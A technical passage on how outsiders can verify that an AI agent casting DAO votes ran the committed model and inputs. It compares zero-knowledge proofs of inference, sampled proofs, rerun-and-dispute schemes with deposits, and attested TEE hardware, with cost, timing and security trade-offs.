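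These figures are not strictly comparable. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that the zkPyTorch preprint does not describe its experimental setup. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) objects that zkLLM focuses on particular components, such as softmax, and does not prove a complete answer. It makes the same objection to zkGPT, which Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) used to prove a run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. zkGPT handled only a single token.

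In Solberg's comparison, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token. FlashProve can handle Maverick, a much larger model, because Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, and the proof needs to cover only those. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that batching requests also increases the system's speed, from 17 tokens proved per second with one request to 111 with 24.

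Other designs are meant to make proofs smaller or more flexible. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer of the model separately, so many machines can share the work, and links the layers with hashes. A checker who skips some layers loses the full guarantee. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) assembles proofs from reusable parts, one for each type of operation, and reports smaller proofs and checks that need less computation than those of earlier systems. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof from one answer to an agent's whole run, including calls to tools that the provider hosts.

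### The $2 million vote

The agent in the example reads 12,000 tokens and writes 800, using a model with 8 billion parameters. The estimates below assume that every token takes the same time and that one machine (or, for zkPyTorch, one processor core) does all the work. They make no adjustment for model size.

| System and model | 800 output tokens | All 12,800 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| zkPyTorch, Llama-3 8B | 33 hours | 22 days |
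| DeepProve, Gemma 3 | 9 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 18 seconds | under 7 minutes |

The DeepProve figures are probably too low for this agent, since the Gemma 3 model is likely smaller than the agent's. The last figure, 398 seconds, is conservative because Solberg measured it for 16,384 tokens, which is more than the agent handles, and on a model four times as large as the agent's.

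The model writes each output token using stored results from processing the prompt. If only the output tokens were proved, an operator could invent those results and steer the vote. The outsider therefore needs a proof that also covers the processing of the prompt (the right-hand column).

The common criticism that these proofs are too slow is fair for a chatbot, whose user is waiting for a reply, but the voting agent in the example has more time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) calls the overhead prohibitive, at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. In May, Xia and colleagues wrote that current proof systems could not verify a 13-billion-parameter model at all. In the example, the agent reads the forum as it stood at the end of day five, and the vote closes two days later.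 A proof that took seven minutes, or even 2.5 hours, would be ready in time. Only at the speed reported for zkPyTorch would the proof miss the deadline, unless the operator could spread the work over a dozen or more cores.

Cost isn't a serious obstacle either. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model, but running the model is cheap. Solberg prices a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so the proof for this vote would cost at most about 28 cents. If 10,000 members each had their own agent, the total would be up to $2,800 per proposal, which is small for a $2 million decision but too much for a $500 grant. Proving several requests together can lower the total. Lim and Yong did this with 12 requests for less than a sixth of the cost of separate proofs.

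Limits on text length can matter more than proving time. FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, so the agent could not give it the forum thread. By default it also checks only one token, the model's most likely next word, and it does not check random sampling. That would be enough for an agent that answers "for" or "against" immediately, but not for one that first writes 600 words of reasons, because the operator could have altered the reasons. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard, but the operator could still cut the reply short. If a model wrote "for", then raised an objection and changed its answer, the operator could submit only the first part. Sable's proof prevents this by including the rule for when the model stops.

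### Checking the proof in a smart contract

So far the outsider has checked the proof on an ordinary computer. If a smart contract checks it instead, the contract can refuse any ballot without a valid proof. Ethereum's ERC-7992 is a standard for contracts of this kind. It has two parts:

- A registry gives each model a number and stores hashes of its weights, its structure and the key needed to check its proofs.
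- A verifier contract takes the model's number, a commitment to the inputs, the output and the proof. If anything fails to match, it cancels the whole transaction.

The member could then delegate her 40,000 tokens to a contract instead of an address whose key the operator holds. The contract would check the proof, read "for" from the proved output and cast that ballot. This would also settle most of claim 6, since the operator could not sign "against".

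The standard leaves some security problems for developers to solve. A model's owner can replace the hashes under the same number, so the DAO's contract should store the hashes as well as the number. The input commitment needs a one-time value and, for a vote, the proposal's number, so that operators can't reuse old proofs. The standard's sample code also contains a placeholder that accepts every proof, including invalid ones, until the developer replaces it.

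The main obstacle is the size of the proofs. In late 2025 Ethereum charged about 40 gas per byte for transactions with a lot of data. At that rate, just submitting a FlashProve proof would use about 750 million gas, more than 12 full blocks' worth. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens would need more than 90 blocks. NanoZK's 83 KB proof would easily fit in one block, but that size is for a model with only 12 layers.

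The usual solution is recursion, in which the operator makes a second, small proof that the large proof passed its check. ZK-DeepSeek merges its proofs this way until one proof of fixed size remains. Solberg has built only some of the parts that Sable would need for this. Much of the work of checking a proof is hashing. Solberg has cut the hashing steps from 17.8 million to 4.2 million, but the second proof would still have to cover all 4.2 million.

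Until recursion is ready, a DAO could have people check the large proof on their own computers and report the result to the contract. ERC-7992 suggests something similar to save gas. But unless the report comes with its own small proof, the DAO has to trust whoever sends it. It might be better to publish the large proof before the timelock begins, so that any member can check it and warn the others if it fails. This would work only if someone had the power to cancel the payment.

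A contract can cheaply check a proof of a much smaller calculation. DAO-Agent, a 2025 design for groups of AI agents that work together and share a reward, computes a score for each agent's contribution outside the blockchain and gives the contract a proof that the scores are correct. The scores are Shapley values, which average what an agent adds over every order in which the group could form. Suppose agent A would earn $10 alone, agent B would earn $20 alone, and together they earn $40. A adds $10 if it joins first and $20 if it joins second, so its score is $15, and B's is $25.

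The proof shows that $15 and $25 follow from the recorded results, but not which model either agent ran, what the agent read or how it reached its answer. A DAO could use such scores to pay its agents fairly, but an operator who typed every answer by hand would get an equally valid proof.

### Proving only a sample

Operators can generate proofs much faster by proving only part of the computation. In the protocol that Anchuri and colleagues propose, the operator commits to all the intermediate results in a Merkle tree. The checker then picks random paths from the output back to the input, and the operator reveals the few values along them. This reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds but makes the proofs somewhat larger.

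Sampling weakens soundness, the guarantee that a false result will fail the check. Cheating is practically impossible with a full proof, but a sampled proof can miss the false part. The method also assumes that models that behave differently produce recognisably different intermediate results. Anchuri and colleagues tested this on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, and all the natural attacks they tried failed, though a cleverer one might still work. One of the attacks swapped the final scores the model gave to possible outputs, which is close to what an operator would do to turn "for" into "against".

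Lim and Yong's sampling method makes the risk easier to calculate. They divide a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks and commit to the values at every boundary. The operator must always prove the first and last chunks, plus a random sample of the other 161. If *b* of those are false and the checker samples *s*, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1-\binom{161-b}{s}\Big/\binom{161}{s}$$

Their test used three samples (*s* = 3), so a single false chunk had a 1.9% chance of detection. With 20 samples, the chance would be 12.4%. The test took 21 minutes on a computer with 2 TB of memory, and the proof was only about 4.6 MB.

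Repeated checks make up for a low chance of detection only if the operator cheats repeatedly. If each check has a 1.9% chance of catching a cheating operator, it takes 37 independent checks to reach an even chance of catching them and 160 to reach 95%. A company that answers millions of queries would soon reach that many checks, but an agent that casts ten important votes a year would not, and its operator might cheat only once.

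Penalties could compensate for a low chance of detection. Suppose the recipients of the $2 million offer the operator $100,000 for a false ballot, payable only if nobody catches it. With a 1.9% chance of detection, the operator's deposit would have to exceed about $5.2 million to make the bribe unprofitable, more than twice the amount at stake.

The operator must also be unable to manipulate the sample. If the software derives the sample from the operator's own commitments, the operator can keep altering the false values slightly until the sample misses them. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on GPT-2. They therefore require the operator to register one set of commitments before anyone can know the sample. The sample could then come from a later random value, such as a block hash, as with the model's random seed.

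Sampling is still useful in voting because the same commitments can support a full proof later. An operator might prove seven of TinyLlama's 47 chunks, in 22% of the time needed to prove them all, and prove the rest if a member asks. A DAO could accept samples for small grants and require full proofs for transfers above a set amount.

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a method that avoids all of the extra work for the servers. Two servers run the model together, and the query stays hidden from them only if they do not collude. The client can verify the answer with 179 MB of stored data, even for a 70-billion-parameter model. This would suit a member who wants to check her own agent, but a DAO would also need evidence that other people can check.

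### Cryptographic assumptions

All these proofs depend on mathematical problems that, as far as is known, nobody can solve. Sable and FlashProve rely mainly on hash functions. If an operator could find two sets of weights with the same hash, they could commit to one and run the other. Solberg also assumes that the hash function's outputs behave like random numbers. Under that assumption, each attempt to pass a false proof has about a 1 in 10³¹ chance of succeeding.

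Lim and Yong's prototype, zkLLM and many other systems with short proofs rely on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. Anthropic expects FlashProve's hash-based proofs to withstand such a computer. Lim and Yong's method also needs secret setup numbers, a weakness it shares with the test voting system described earlier. They generated these numbers themselves for their tests, but a real service would need numbers from a public ceremony.

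Mathematicians might also find a weakness in the cryptography that an ordinary computer could exploit. A flaw in elliptic curves would threaten proofs like zkLLM's but not hash-based proofs. A flaw in BLAKE3, the hash function that Sable uses, could let an operator forge Sable's proofs, and DAOs would have to reject them until developers switched to another function.

If someone broke elliptic curves, forged signatures would be a more urgent problem for DAOs than false proofs. Ethereum's ordinary signatures also use elliptic curves, so an attacker could sign ballots in members' names without faking a proof of the AI's computation.

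Programming mistakes are probably a more immediate danger. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to establish that the FlashProve protocol is sound. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The team wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean, and the fast verifier for everyday use agreed with it on every test proof. The software that produces the proofs has not been checked in this way, but errors there matter less to a DAO because a sound verifier will reject a false proof whatever produced it.

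A DAO needs a way to replace its verifier if someone finds a flaw in it. But whoever can replace the verifier can also install one that accepts false proofs. A timelock on the replacement would give members time to inspect the new code, though it would also leave the known flaw unfixed for a few more days.

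## Re-running the model and disputing wrong results

Anyone who has the committed model, prompt, inputs and seed can also check an agent's output by running the model again and comparing the results. Under optimistic verification, a contract accepts the operator's output unless somebody reruns the model, gets a different result and wins a dispute before a deadline. Like a zero-knowledge proof, this covers claims 2 and 4 but can't show that the forum posts were genuine. Nobody has to compute a proof, but two correct runs have to produce the same text, which ordinary AI software does not guarantee.

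### Why honest runs can differ

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the same machine may add rounded numbers in a different order and so get a different total. A server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently depending on the batch size. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

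Tiny rounding errors can change which word a model picks when two are almost equally likely. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three small models on three types of Nvidia chip. At about 1% of positions in the text, the model's first choice was at most about 10% likelier than its second. Once one word changes, the rest of the answer often changes too. Depending on the model and the test, 31% to 100% of problems got different text on at least two of the chips. Even on a single type of chip, up to 25% of pairs of runs differed. If the voting agent's model behaved like these, an honest rerun of its 800-token answer on another type of chip would differ somewhere roughly 80% to 99% of the time.

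Small differences in settings have similar effects. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared two 16-bit number formats on the same hardware and found that 49% to 100% of prompts got different answers. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's test runs, which spanned two days, differed on up to 37.6% of prompts solely because its standard prompt includes the current date. Someone who checks a Friday ballot on Sunday would have the same problem unless the operator had committed to the date.

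Most differences in wording would not change a vote. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied only the load on a server, and the final answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. A DAO could therefore compare only the choice, "for" or "against". But at that rate an honest operator would still be falsely accused about once in 40 votes, and probably more often when the decision is close.

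### Adding in a fixed order

Software that adds numbers in the same order every time can make a model's answers repeatable. When Thinking Machines Lab tried this, all 1,000 answers to a prompt about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with this method and 26 without it.

A busy server could lose much more than that. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed repeatable output forced all 11 requests in progress onto slower routines, and total output fell by 56%. Newer methods slow the server much less. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast routines already give the same result whatever the batch, and that results vary because the software switches between routines as the load changes. Their system holds only those choices constant, and each token takes 4% to 17% longer than usual. *BlockLock* (2026) instead gives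 the chip a batch of the same shape every time, and reports 5.4% to 6.9% of extra time.

Getting identical results on different types of chip is harder. In *EigenAI* (2026), Alves, Stephens and colleagues got identical results in all 10,000 runs on Nvidia's H100 chips, but none of the results matched between an H100 and an older A100. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), 32-bit numbers almost eliminate the variation because they make the rounding errors so small. Cooper and colleagues found that an earlier 32-bit method still produced different text on up to 0.5% of problems. They also fixed the order of the sums and avoided the chips' fast matrix units, which round differently in each generation. The text then matched on all three chips in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, and a single problem differed in the twelfth.

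The extra time hardly matters for a voting agent, because a run that takes under a minute could take twice as long and still finish days before the vote closes. The operator's main burden is committing to many more details. A request to EigenAI, for instance, specifies the software package, chip type, driver version, seed and rule for choosing words. Alves and colleagues traced some of their early mismatches to faulty memory and fixed them by turning on error correction. Without it, an honest operator could lose a deposit because of a bad memory chip.

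### The dispute game

Conway, So and colleagues (2024), in *opML*, describe how a contract that is far too slow to run a language model can still settle a dispute about one:

1. The operator runs the model, posts the result and puts down a deposit.
2. Checkers, who also put down deposits, rerun the model. One who gets a different result opens a dispute.
3. The challenger posts a hash of the computation's state at the halfway point, and the operator agrees or disagrees with it.
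4. If they agree, their first disagreement must lie in the second half. Otherwise it lies in the first half. They repeat this on the relevant half until a single step remains.
5. The contract carries out that step itself, and whoever was wrong loses their deposit. So does anyone who fails to reply in time.
6. If no challenge succeeds before the deadline, the result stands.

*Game of Coding* (2026) gives a small example in which a model consists of four functions applied in turn. If both sides agree on the second function's result but not the third's, the contract only has to run the third function.

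Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, so a trace of *n* steps needs log₂ *n* rounds, rounded up. A trace of 2⁴⁰ steps, or about 1.1 trillion, takes 40 rounds to narrow to a single step, and doubling the computation adds only one more. The agent in the $2 million vote performs about 2 × 10¹⁴ multiplications and additions, so a dispute about its output would take at least 48 rounds. Conway and colleagues point out that posting several checkpoints at once is faster. With 15 checkpoints, each round cuts the trace into 16 pieces, so 2⁴⁰ steps take only 10 rounds.

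The last step takes little computation because the hash of each state is a Merkle root. The two sides give the contract only the few numbers that the step uses, with proof that they belong to the agreed state. A single multiplication uses almost no gas, even on Ethereum.

The contract in opML imitates a simple processor with at most 4 GB of memory, but the researchers' 7-billion-parameter model needed 26 GB. opML therefore splits the dispute into two phases. In the first, both sides use ordinary graphics cards to find the first operation on which they disagree, such as one matrix multiplication. In the second, only that operation runs on the simple processor, which loads data as it needs it. To make honest runs match, opML uses integers or a slower, software-only form of decimal arithmetic. With integers, the DAO again has to accept a model slightly different from the original.

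The result is safe if at least one honest checker acts in time. Conway and colleagues calculate that with ten checkers, each with a 50% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least one is honest is 99.9%. This assumes the checkers are independent. Ten checkers who all work for the company that wants the $2 million would provide no protection, nor would an honest checker who never reruns the model.

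In 2024 the researchers could fairly argue that zero-knowledge proofs were practical only for small models. Proofs are now fast and cheap enough for this agent. A better reason to prefer disputes now is that a contract can already carry out a single step, while the fastest proofs are still too large for it to check.

### Who does the re-running

In opML, checking happens after the operator posts a result. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes hiring two or more providers from the start, an approach called refereed delegation. If their answers match, the client accepts the answer immediately. If not, a referee compares hashes of their intermediate results, finds the first operation on which they differ and recomputes only that one. The referee's work takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. The client gets the right answer if at least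 one provider is honest, but if all of them collude on the same false answer, the client accepts it.

The member could hire three operators and have a contract cast her ballot only when all three agree or the referee has ruled. But no existing contract can act as this referee. Ethereum has no built-in decimal arithmetic, and Arun and colleagues leave that part to future work. Their software also requires 32-bit numbers and a model that fits on one graphics card. An agent with 8 billion parameters would meet these requirements.

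*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computing time each rerun needs. A model writes one token at a time, but a checker who already has the finished text can process all of it in a single pass. The reduction would be smaller for the voting agent than in the paper's tests, because the agent's prompt is 15 times as long as its answer and the checker still has to process the prompt. VeriLLM also accepts small differences in the intermediate results, so operators and checkers can use different chips.

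This tolerance could help a dishonest operator. If 1% of positions are near-ties, an 800-token answer has about eight of them, and a tolerant check might have to accept either word at each one. The operator would then have at least 2⁸, or 256, acceptable texts. If even a few of these end in a vote "for", the operator can submit one of those. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the system caught four kinds of cheating, such as using a compressed model or stopping early, more than 99.8% of the time, but none of the four involved choosing between near-tied words.

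VeriLLM selects a few checkers at random for each answer, and some of these committees will have a dishonest majority. If 30 of 100 registered checkers are dishonest, they will hold at least three of five seats about 16% of the time. If a committee rejects an operator's answer, the operator can appeal to a larger committee, which protects honest operators. If a committee accepts a false answer, the operator has no reason to appeal, so the system depends on an honest checker to submit a zero-knowledge proof of the error. For a DAO with $2 million at stake, accepting a false ballot is a more serious mistake than rejecting a correct one.

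EigenAI, from the company Eigen Labs, relies on people who pledge a second time the money they have already deposited to help secure Ethereum. The operator posts the request and answer in encrypted form. If someone challenges the answer, a committee reruns the model inside protected hardware, which keeps the member's mandate private. The answer stands only if at least two-thirds of the committee get exactly the same bytes. Someone who bribed just over a third of the committee could therefore make an honest operator lose a deposit. The encryption also prevents outsiders from rerunning the model to find out which ballots to challenge. They can ask for a cheap audit by a few randomly chosen committee members, but these audits carry no penalties.

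| System | What has to hold | Extra work | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| opML | One honest checker acts in time | One rerun per checker | Ran a 7-billion-parameter model on an ordinary PC |
| Verde | One hired provider is honest | At least twice the work, and each run takes 58% (Llama-1B) to 98% (Llama-8B) longer on an A100 | The referee recomputes one operation |
| VeriLLM | Most registered checkers are honest | About 1% of the cost of a run, though checking made up 3.5% of response time | Caught over 99.8% of simulated cheating |
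| EigenAI | Two-thirds of the pledged money belongs to honest people, and the hardware is secure | Matrix routines 2% to 5% slower, plus reruns after a challenge | 10,000 identical runs on H100 chips |

Alves and colleagues name DAO governance as one use for EigenAI, but none of these four papers tested its system on a real vote.

### How large the deposit must be

Let *G* be what the operator gains from a false vote, *S* the deposit, and *p* the chance that somebody detects the fraud and wins the dispute. If the operator keeps the gain even when caught, cheating brings in *G* and costs *pS* on average. It does not pay if

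$$pS > G,\qquad\text{or}\qquad S > \frac{G}{p}$$

Alves and colleagues use a milder condition, in which the operator gets *G* only if nobody catches the fraud:

$$(1-p)\,G - pS < 0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad S > \frac{(1-p)\,G}{p}$$

A DAO can't know the terms of a secret bribe, so the stricter rule is safer. The table shows the amount the operator's deposit would have to exceed under each rule.

| Gain from a false vote | Rule | 50% detection | 10% detection |
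|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Strict | $4 million | $20 million |
| $2 million | Milder | $2 million | $18 million |
| $100,000 | Strict | $200,000 | $1 million |
| $100,000 | Milder | $100,000 | $900,000 |

The first two rows assume that the false ballot is worth the full $2 million to the team that would receive the payment. One ballot of 40,000 tokens will rarely decide the result. If it had a 5% chance of doing so, the team should pay no more than $100,000 for it. But an operator who runs agents for hundreds of members could decide the vote alone, and the gain could then approach $2 million. The deposit also has to cover every vote open at the same time, since an operator could cheat on five proposals in one week and lose the deposit only once.

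Rewards for challengers can weaken the penalty. EigenAI gives the successful challenger part of the operator's deposit. An operator who expects to get caught could open a second account, challenge their own false ballot before anyone else does and collect the reward. If challengers receive 40% of the deposit, the operator loses only 60% of it, and the $4 million in the table becomes about $6.7 million.

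Large deposits are expensive even when nobody cheats. At an interest rate of 5% a year, locking up $20 million for two weeks costs about $38,000, while a zero-knowledge proof of the agent's run costs less than 28 cents. For a $5,000 grant, the strict rule requires a deposit of only $10,000 if the chance of detecting cheating is 50%, and locking that up for two weeks costs about $19. This fits Xia and colleagues' view that economic bonds may be enough for lower-risk agents, while high-stakes ones need cryptographic guarantees.

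### Why checkers may stop checking

The detection rate depends on how often people check, but they have little reason to check if they never find anything. If everyone stops checking, operators can cheat without being caught, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma.

Conway and colleagues model it as a game between one operator and one checker. Let *c* be the cost of running the model, *R* the reward for catching a fraud and *L* what the checker personally loses if a fraud succeeds. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour, the operator cheats with probability *q* and the checker checks with probability *p*:

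$$q=\frac{c}{R+L},\qquad p=\frac{G+c}{G+S}$$

Suppose a rerun costs 10 cents, the reward is $1,000 and the checker has no personal stake in the vote. Then *q* is 1 in 10,000. If operators cheat less often than that, checking loses money. With a gain of $100,000 and a deposit of $1 million, *p* is 9.1%. In this model, a larger deposit makes people check less often but leaves the amount of fraud unchanged, because *S* does not appear in the formula for *q*. To reduce fraud, the DAO has to pay challengers more or make checking cheaper.

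The danger is probably smaller than the model predicts when a vote is controversial. A member who strongly opposes the $2 million payment has a lot to lose from a false ballot and can rerun the agent's model for pennies. Routine proposals that nobody cares about are at greater risk, and members would most like to leave these votes to agents.

Conway and colleagues propose an "attention challenge" to ensure that checkers keep rerunning the model. The operator first publishes only a hash of the result. Each checker hashes the result together with their own address and must respond if this second hash falls below a set number. Checkers need the result to know whether they must respond, and those who wrongly stay silent pay a penalty. If a rerun costs 10 cents and a checker has a 1% chance of having to respond, the penalty must exceed $10 to make checking worthwhile.

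For a vote, the hash would have to cover the model's full text output. If it covered only the choice, a lazy checker could try "for" and "against" without running the model. Checkers could also share the output of one run, so the method shows that each of them has the answer without showing who computed it.

VeriLLM has a similar safeguard. Each checker commits to a Merkle root of their own intermediate results and must then reveal the values at positions the system picks at random, which a checker who skipped the work can't do correctly.

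### Fitting a dispute into the vote

The agent reads the forum at the end of day five, 48 hours before voting closes. Suppose the member has delegated her tokens to a contract that holds the ballot for a 24-hour challenge period, during which checkers can open a dispute. Each side has 30 minutes to reply in each round, so a dispute of 48 rounds could last 48 hours. If it began at the end of the challenge period, it would finish a day after the vote closed, and the ballot would not count even if the operator was honest. With 15 checkpoints per round, the dispute would need only 12 rounds, which would take at most 12 hours, and the contract could release the ballot within 36 hours.

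Hostile checkers could still use up the remaining time. In opML, several of them can challenge a correct result one after another, and Conway and colleagues include one full dispute per hostile checker when they estimate the longest delay. At 12 hours each, four false challenges would delay an honest ballot by 48 hours and keep 40,000 votes out of the count. The attackers would lose four deposits, so those deposits must be worth more in total than blocking the ballot is worth to its opponents.

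Alternatively, the agent could vote immediately and let any dispute continue after the vote closes. No honest ballot would then miss the deadline, but a false one would be counted, and in most on-chain votes nobody could correct it. Switching 40,000 votes between "for" and "against" shifts the margin by 80,000, so a false ballot changes the outcome only if the proposal passed or failed by less than that. If one operator runs 100 agents of this size, the threshold rises to 8 million votes.

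In a close vote, the timelock has to end after the dispute does. With the slower, 48-round procedure, a challenge to a ballot cast at the end of day five could last until the end of day eight. A three-day timelock that started when voting closed would then leave two days for somebody with the authority to cancel the payment to do so. With a 12-hour timelock, the team would already have the $2 million when the contract ruled the ballot false. The operator would lose the deposit, but the DAO would recover nothing unless the rules sent part of the deposit to the treasury.

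A DAO could instead write its timelock contract to block a payment while a relevant dispute is open. Anyone could then delay a payment by starting a dispute, including a rival team that wants the software developers to run out of money. The DAO would need to set challengers' deposits high enough to deter this, but low enough that an ordinary member who finds a false ballot can afford to challenge it.

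## Running the agent in attested hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is part of a chip that isolates a program from the machine's owner. The chip encrypts the program's memory with keys that the owner's operating system never has. It can also sign an attestation, a statement of which program is running. If the voting agent runs in a TEE, an outsider can check the attestation instead of checking a proof or rerunning the model. The model can still use ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and it doesn't matter if two honest runs produce different text. But the outsider has to trust the chip's manufacturer and, as attacks published in 2025 showed, everyone with physical access to the machine.

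### From start-up to ballot

The two main versions for server processors, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, isolate a whole virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer. The steps below add a voting key to the TDX procedure that Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) describe in *EnclaveX*:

1. The operator publishes the agent's code in a form that anyone can build and hash.
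2. The operator starts the agent. As it boots, the machine hashes the software it loads, and these hashes are the measurements.
3. The agent creates a signing key inside the TEE, where the operator can't read it.
4. The chip puts the measurements in a report, together with the address that belongs to the new key. An isolated signing program on the same machine signs the report with a key that Intel has certified.
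5. A contract, or anyone with a computer, checks the signature against Intel's certificates and compares the measurements with the hashes of the published code.
6. The member delegates her 40,000 tokens to the address. The agent reads the proposal and the forum thread, runs the model and signs the ballot.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* says a TEE also disables debugging features such as breakpoints. The operator therefore can't pause the agent and change its answer.

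Checking a TDX attestation in an Ethereum contract takes about 4 to 5 million gas, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. That is less than a tenth of a block in late 2025, whereas a Sable proof is far too large for one block. The contract has to check the attestation only once for each key, and each ballot after that needs only an ordinary signature.

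A proof of inference covers only the model's output, so an operator who has the signing key can still change "for" to "against" unless a special contract casts the ballot. Running the agent in a TEE prevents this, because the program that reads the output also signs the ballot and nobody else has the key. The DAO can keep its existing voting contract, which treats the agent's address like any other. Nous Research used the same approach to give an AI agent sole control of an email account, a Twitter account and a wallet.

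| Claim | What attested hardware can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Authorisation | The program contains a particular mandate | Whether the member agreed to it |
| 2. Model, prompt and code | The program matches the published code | The weights, which need their own hash |
| 3. Inputs | The program fetched the forum thread itself | Whether the forum's server sent the true and complete thread |
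| 4. Output | The program ran the model | Whether the operator restarted it to get another answer |
| 5. Rationale | The text is the model's own | Whether the reasons had anything to do with the choice |
| 6. Ballot | Only the program could have signed it | Whether the operator held it back |
| 7. Changes | New code has new measurements | Who may approve new code |

Restarts are possible because the operator still controls the power and the network. An operator who can read each ballot before passing it on could keep discarding ballots and restarting the agent until it votes the way they want. Taking the model's random seed from a later block hash, as described earlier, would remove most of the benefit of restarting. Running copies of the agent with several hosting companies would make it harder to withhold a ballot.

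### Graphics processors and the model's weights

A language model of this size normally runs on a graphics processor (GPU), so the protection must cover that chip too. Nvidia's H100 and its successors have a confidential mode, which encrypts the data passing between the main processor and the GPU. The GPU also has its own attestation. The verifier sends it a random number, and the GPU returns a signed report that includes it, so an old report won't pass. The verifier then compares the measurements in the report with a list that Nvidia publishes.

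Estimates of the slowdown from confidential mode differ widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found that an H100 lost 4% to 8% of its throughput. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two models on an H100, which produced 18% and 21% more text per second in ordinary mode than in confidential mode. Schambach and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on the newer H200 and measured an overhead of 63% for one request at a time and 35% for 64 at once.

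Software explains much of the difference. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that the GPU calculates just as fast in confidential mode, but each instruction from the main processor takes about 16 microseconds to send instead of 3.5. In a simulated model, software that sent 181 separate instructions per step ran 2.4 times slower in confidential mode, while software that bundled them into one ran only 4% slower. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the vendor Confidential.ai, put the loss at 1% to 3% for well-configured servers and 30% to 40% for standard software. The slowdown matters little to a voting agent, which would finish within three minutes even if its run took three times as long.

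The weights are a bigger problem because the measurements cover what the machine loads when it boots, and software usually reads a model's weights from disk afterwards. An operator could therefore swap in a different model and still pass the check. Tinfoil's *Attestation architecture* explains how the hosting company prevents this. Its software packs the weights into a read-only disk image and computes a root hash for it, much like the Merkle roots described earlier. The root goes into a configuration file, and the hash of that file goes into the settings that the machine measures at boot. The server then checks every block of weights it reads against the root.

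*KNOX* (2026) also ties each answer to the weights. The server hashes the weights once per run and the input and output of every call, then signs these hashes together with the GPU's attestation. This record would be more useful to a DAO than an attestation of the server alone, because it identifies the particular answer behind a vote.

A closed model could pass a similar check if its developer cooperated. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), an open-source server hashes secret weights and includes the hash in its attestation. An auditing program, which also runs in a TEE, tests the weights that have that hash and certifies the scores. Outsiders can then check that the model that voted is the one the auditor tested, without ever receiving the weights. Tinfoil (2026) reports working with the think tank Pour Demain on tests of this kind, in which the weights never leave the TEE.

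### NEAR's shade agents

In *Agent Contract*, the blockchain project NEAR describes its "shade agents", which run in a TEE and act through a smart contract. The contract's owner, preferably a group whose members must sign together, approves lists of code measurements and machines. An agent registers by submitting an attestation that contains its own account name, so nobody can use the attestation to register a different account. The registration expires after a set time. Whenever the agent calls a protected function, such as voting, the contract checks that the registration is still valid and that the code and machine are still approved.

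The agent gets a new key and account every time it restarts, according to NEAR's *Terminology*. If the member in the example delegated to the agent's own account, she would have to delegate again after each restart, so she should delegate to the contract. To vote on another blockchain, the contract can request a signature from a separate group of machines that jointly control a key.

NEAR also published a sample DAO, described in *DAO Agent*, in which such an agent decides on every proposal. The agent fetches the oldest pending proposal and the DAO's manifesto, which serves as its mandate, and sends both to the open-weight model DeepSeek V3. The model must answer "Approved" or "Rejected" and give reasons. The agent submits the vote and the reasons with hashes of the proposal and the manifesto, so the contract can reject a vote based on altered text. This precaution is sensible because the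 servers that supply blockchain data to agents can return false data, as NEAR's *Security Considerations* warns.

The model runs on a different machine from the agent, at the hosting service NEAR AI. That machine has its own attestation, which the sample agent does not check. An outsider can therefore establish which program cast the vote but has to trust NEAR AI about which model answered. The tutorial says full verification will come in a later update. A DAO that copied the sample unchanged would have an agent that appeared fully attested but lacked the evidence for claims 2 and 4.

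Smaller oversights can also make the attestation worthless. NEAR's *Deploying the AI DAO* has developers switch off the check for approved code during local tests. If they forget to restore it, the live contract will accept votes from anyone. The machine may also load different code under the same measurements if a configuration file requests the latest version of a software package instead of a version with a particular hash. Whoever owns the contract can approve new code, so outsiders have to trust the owner too.

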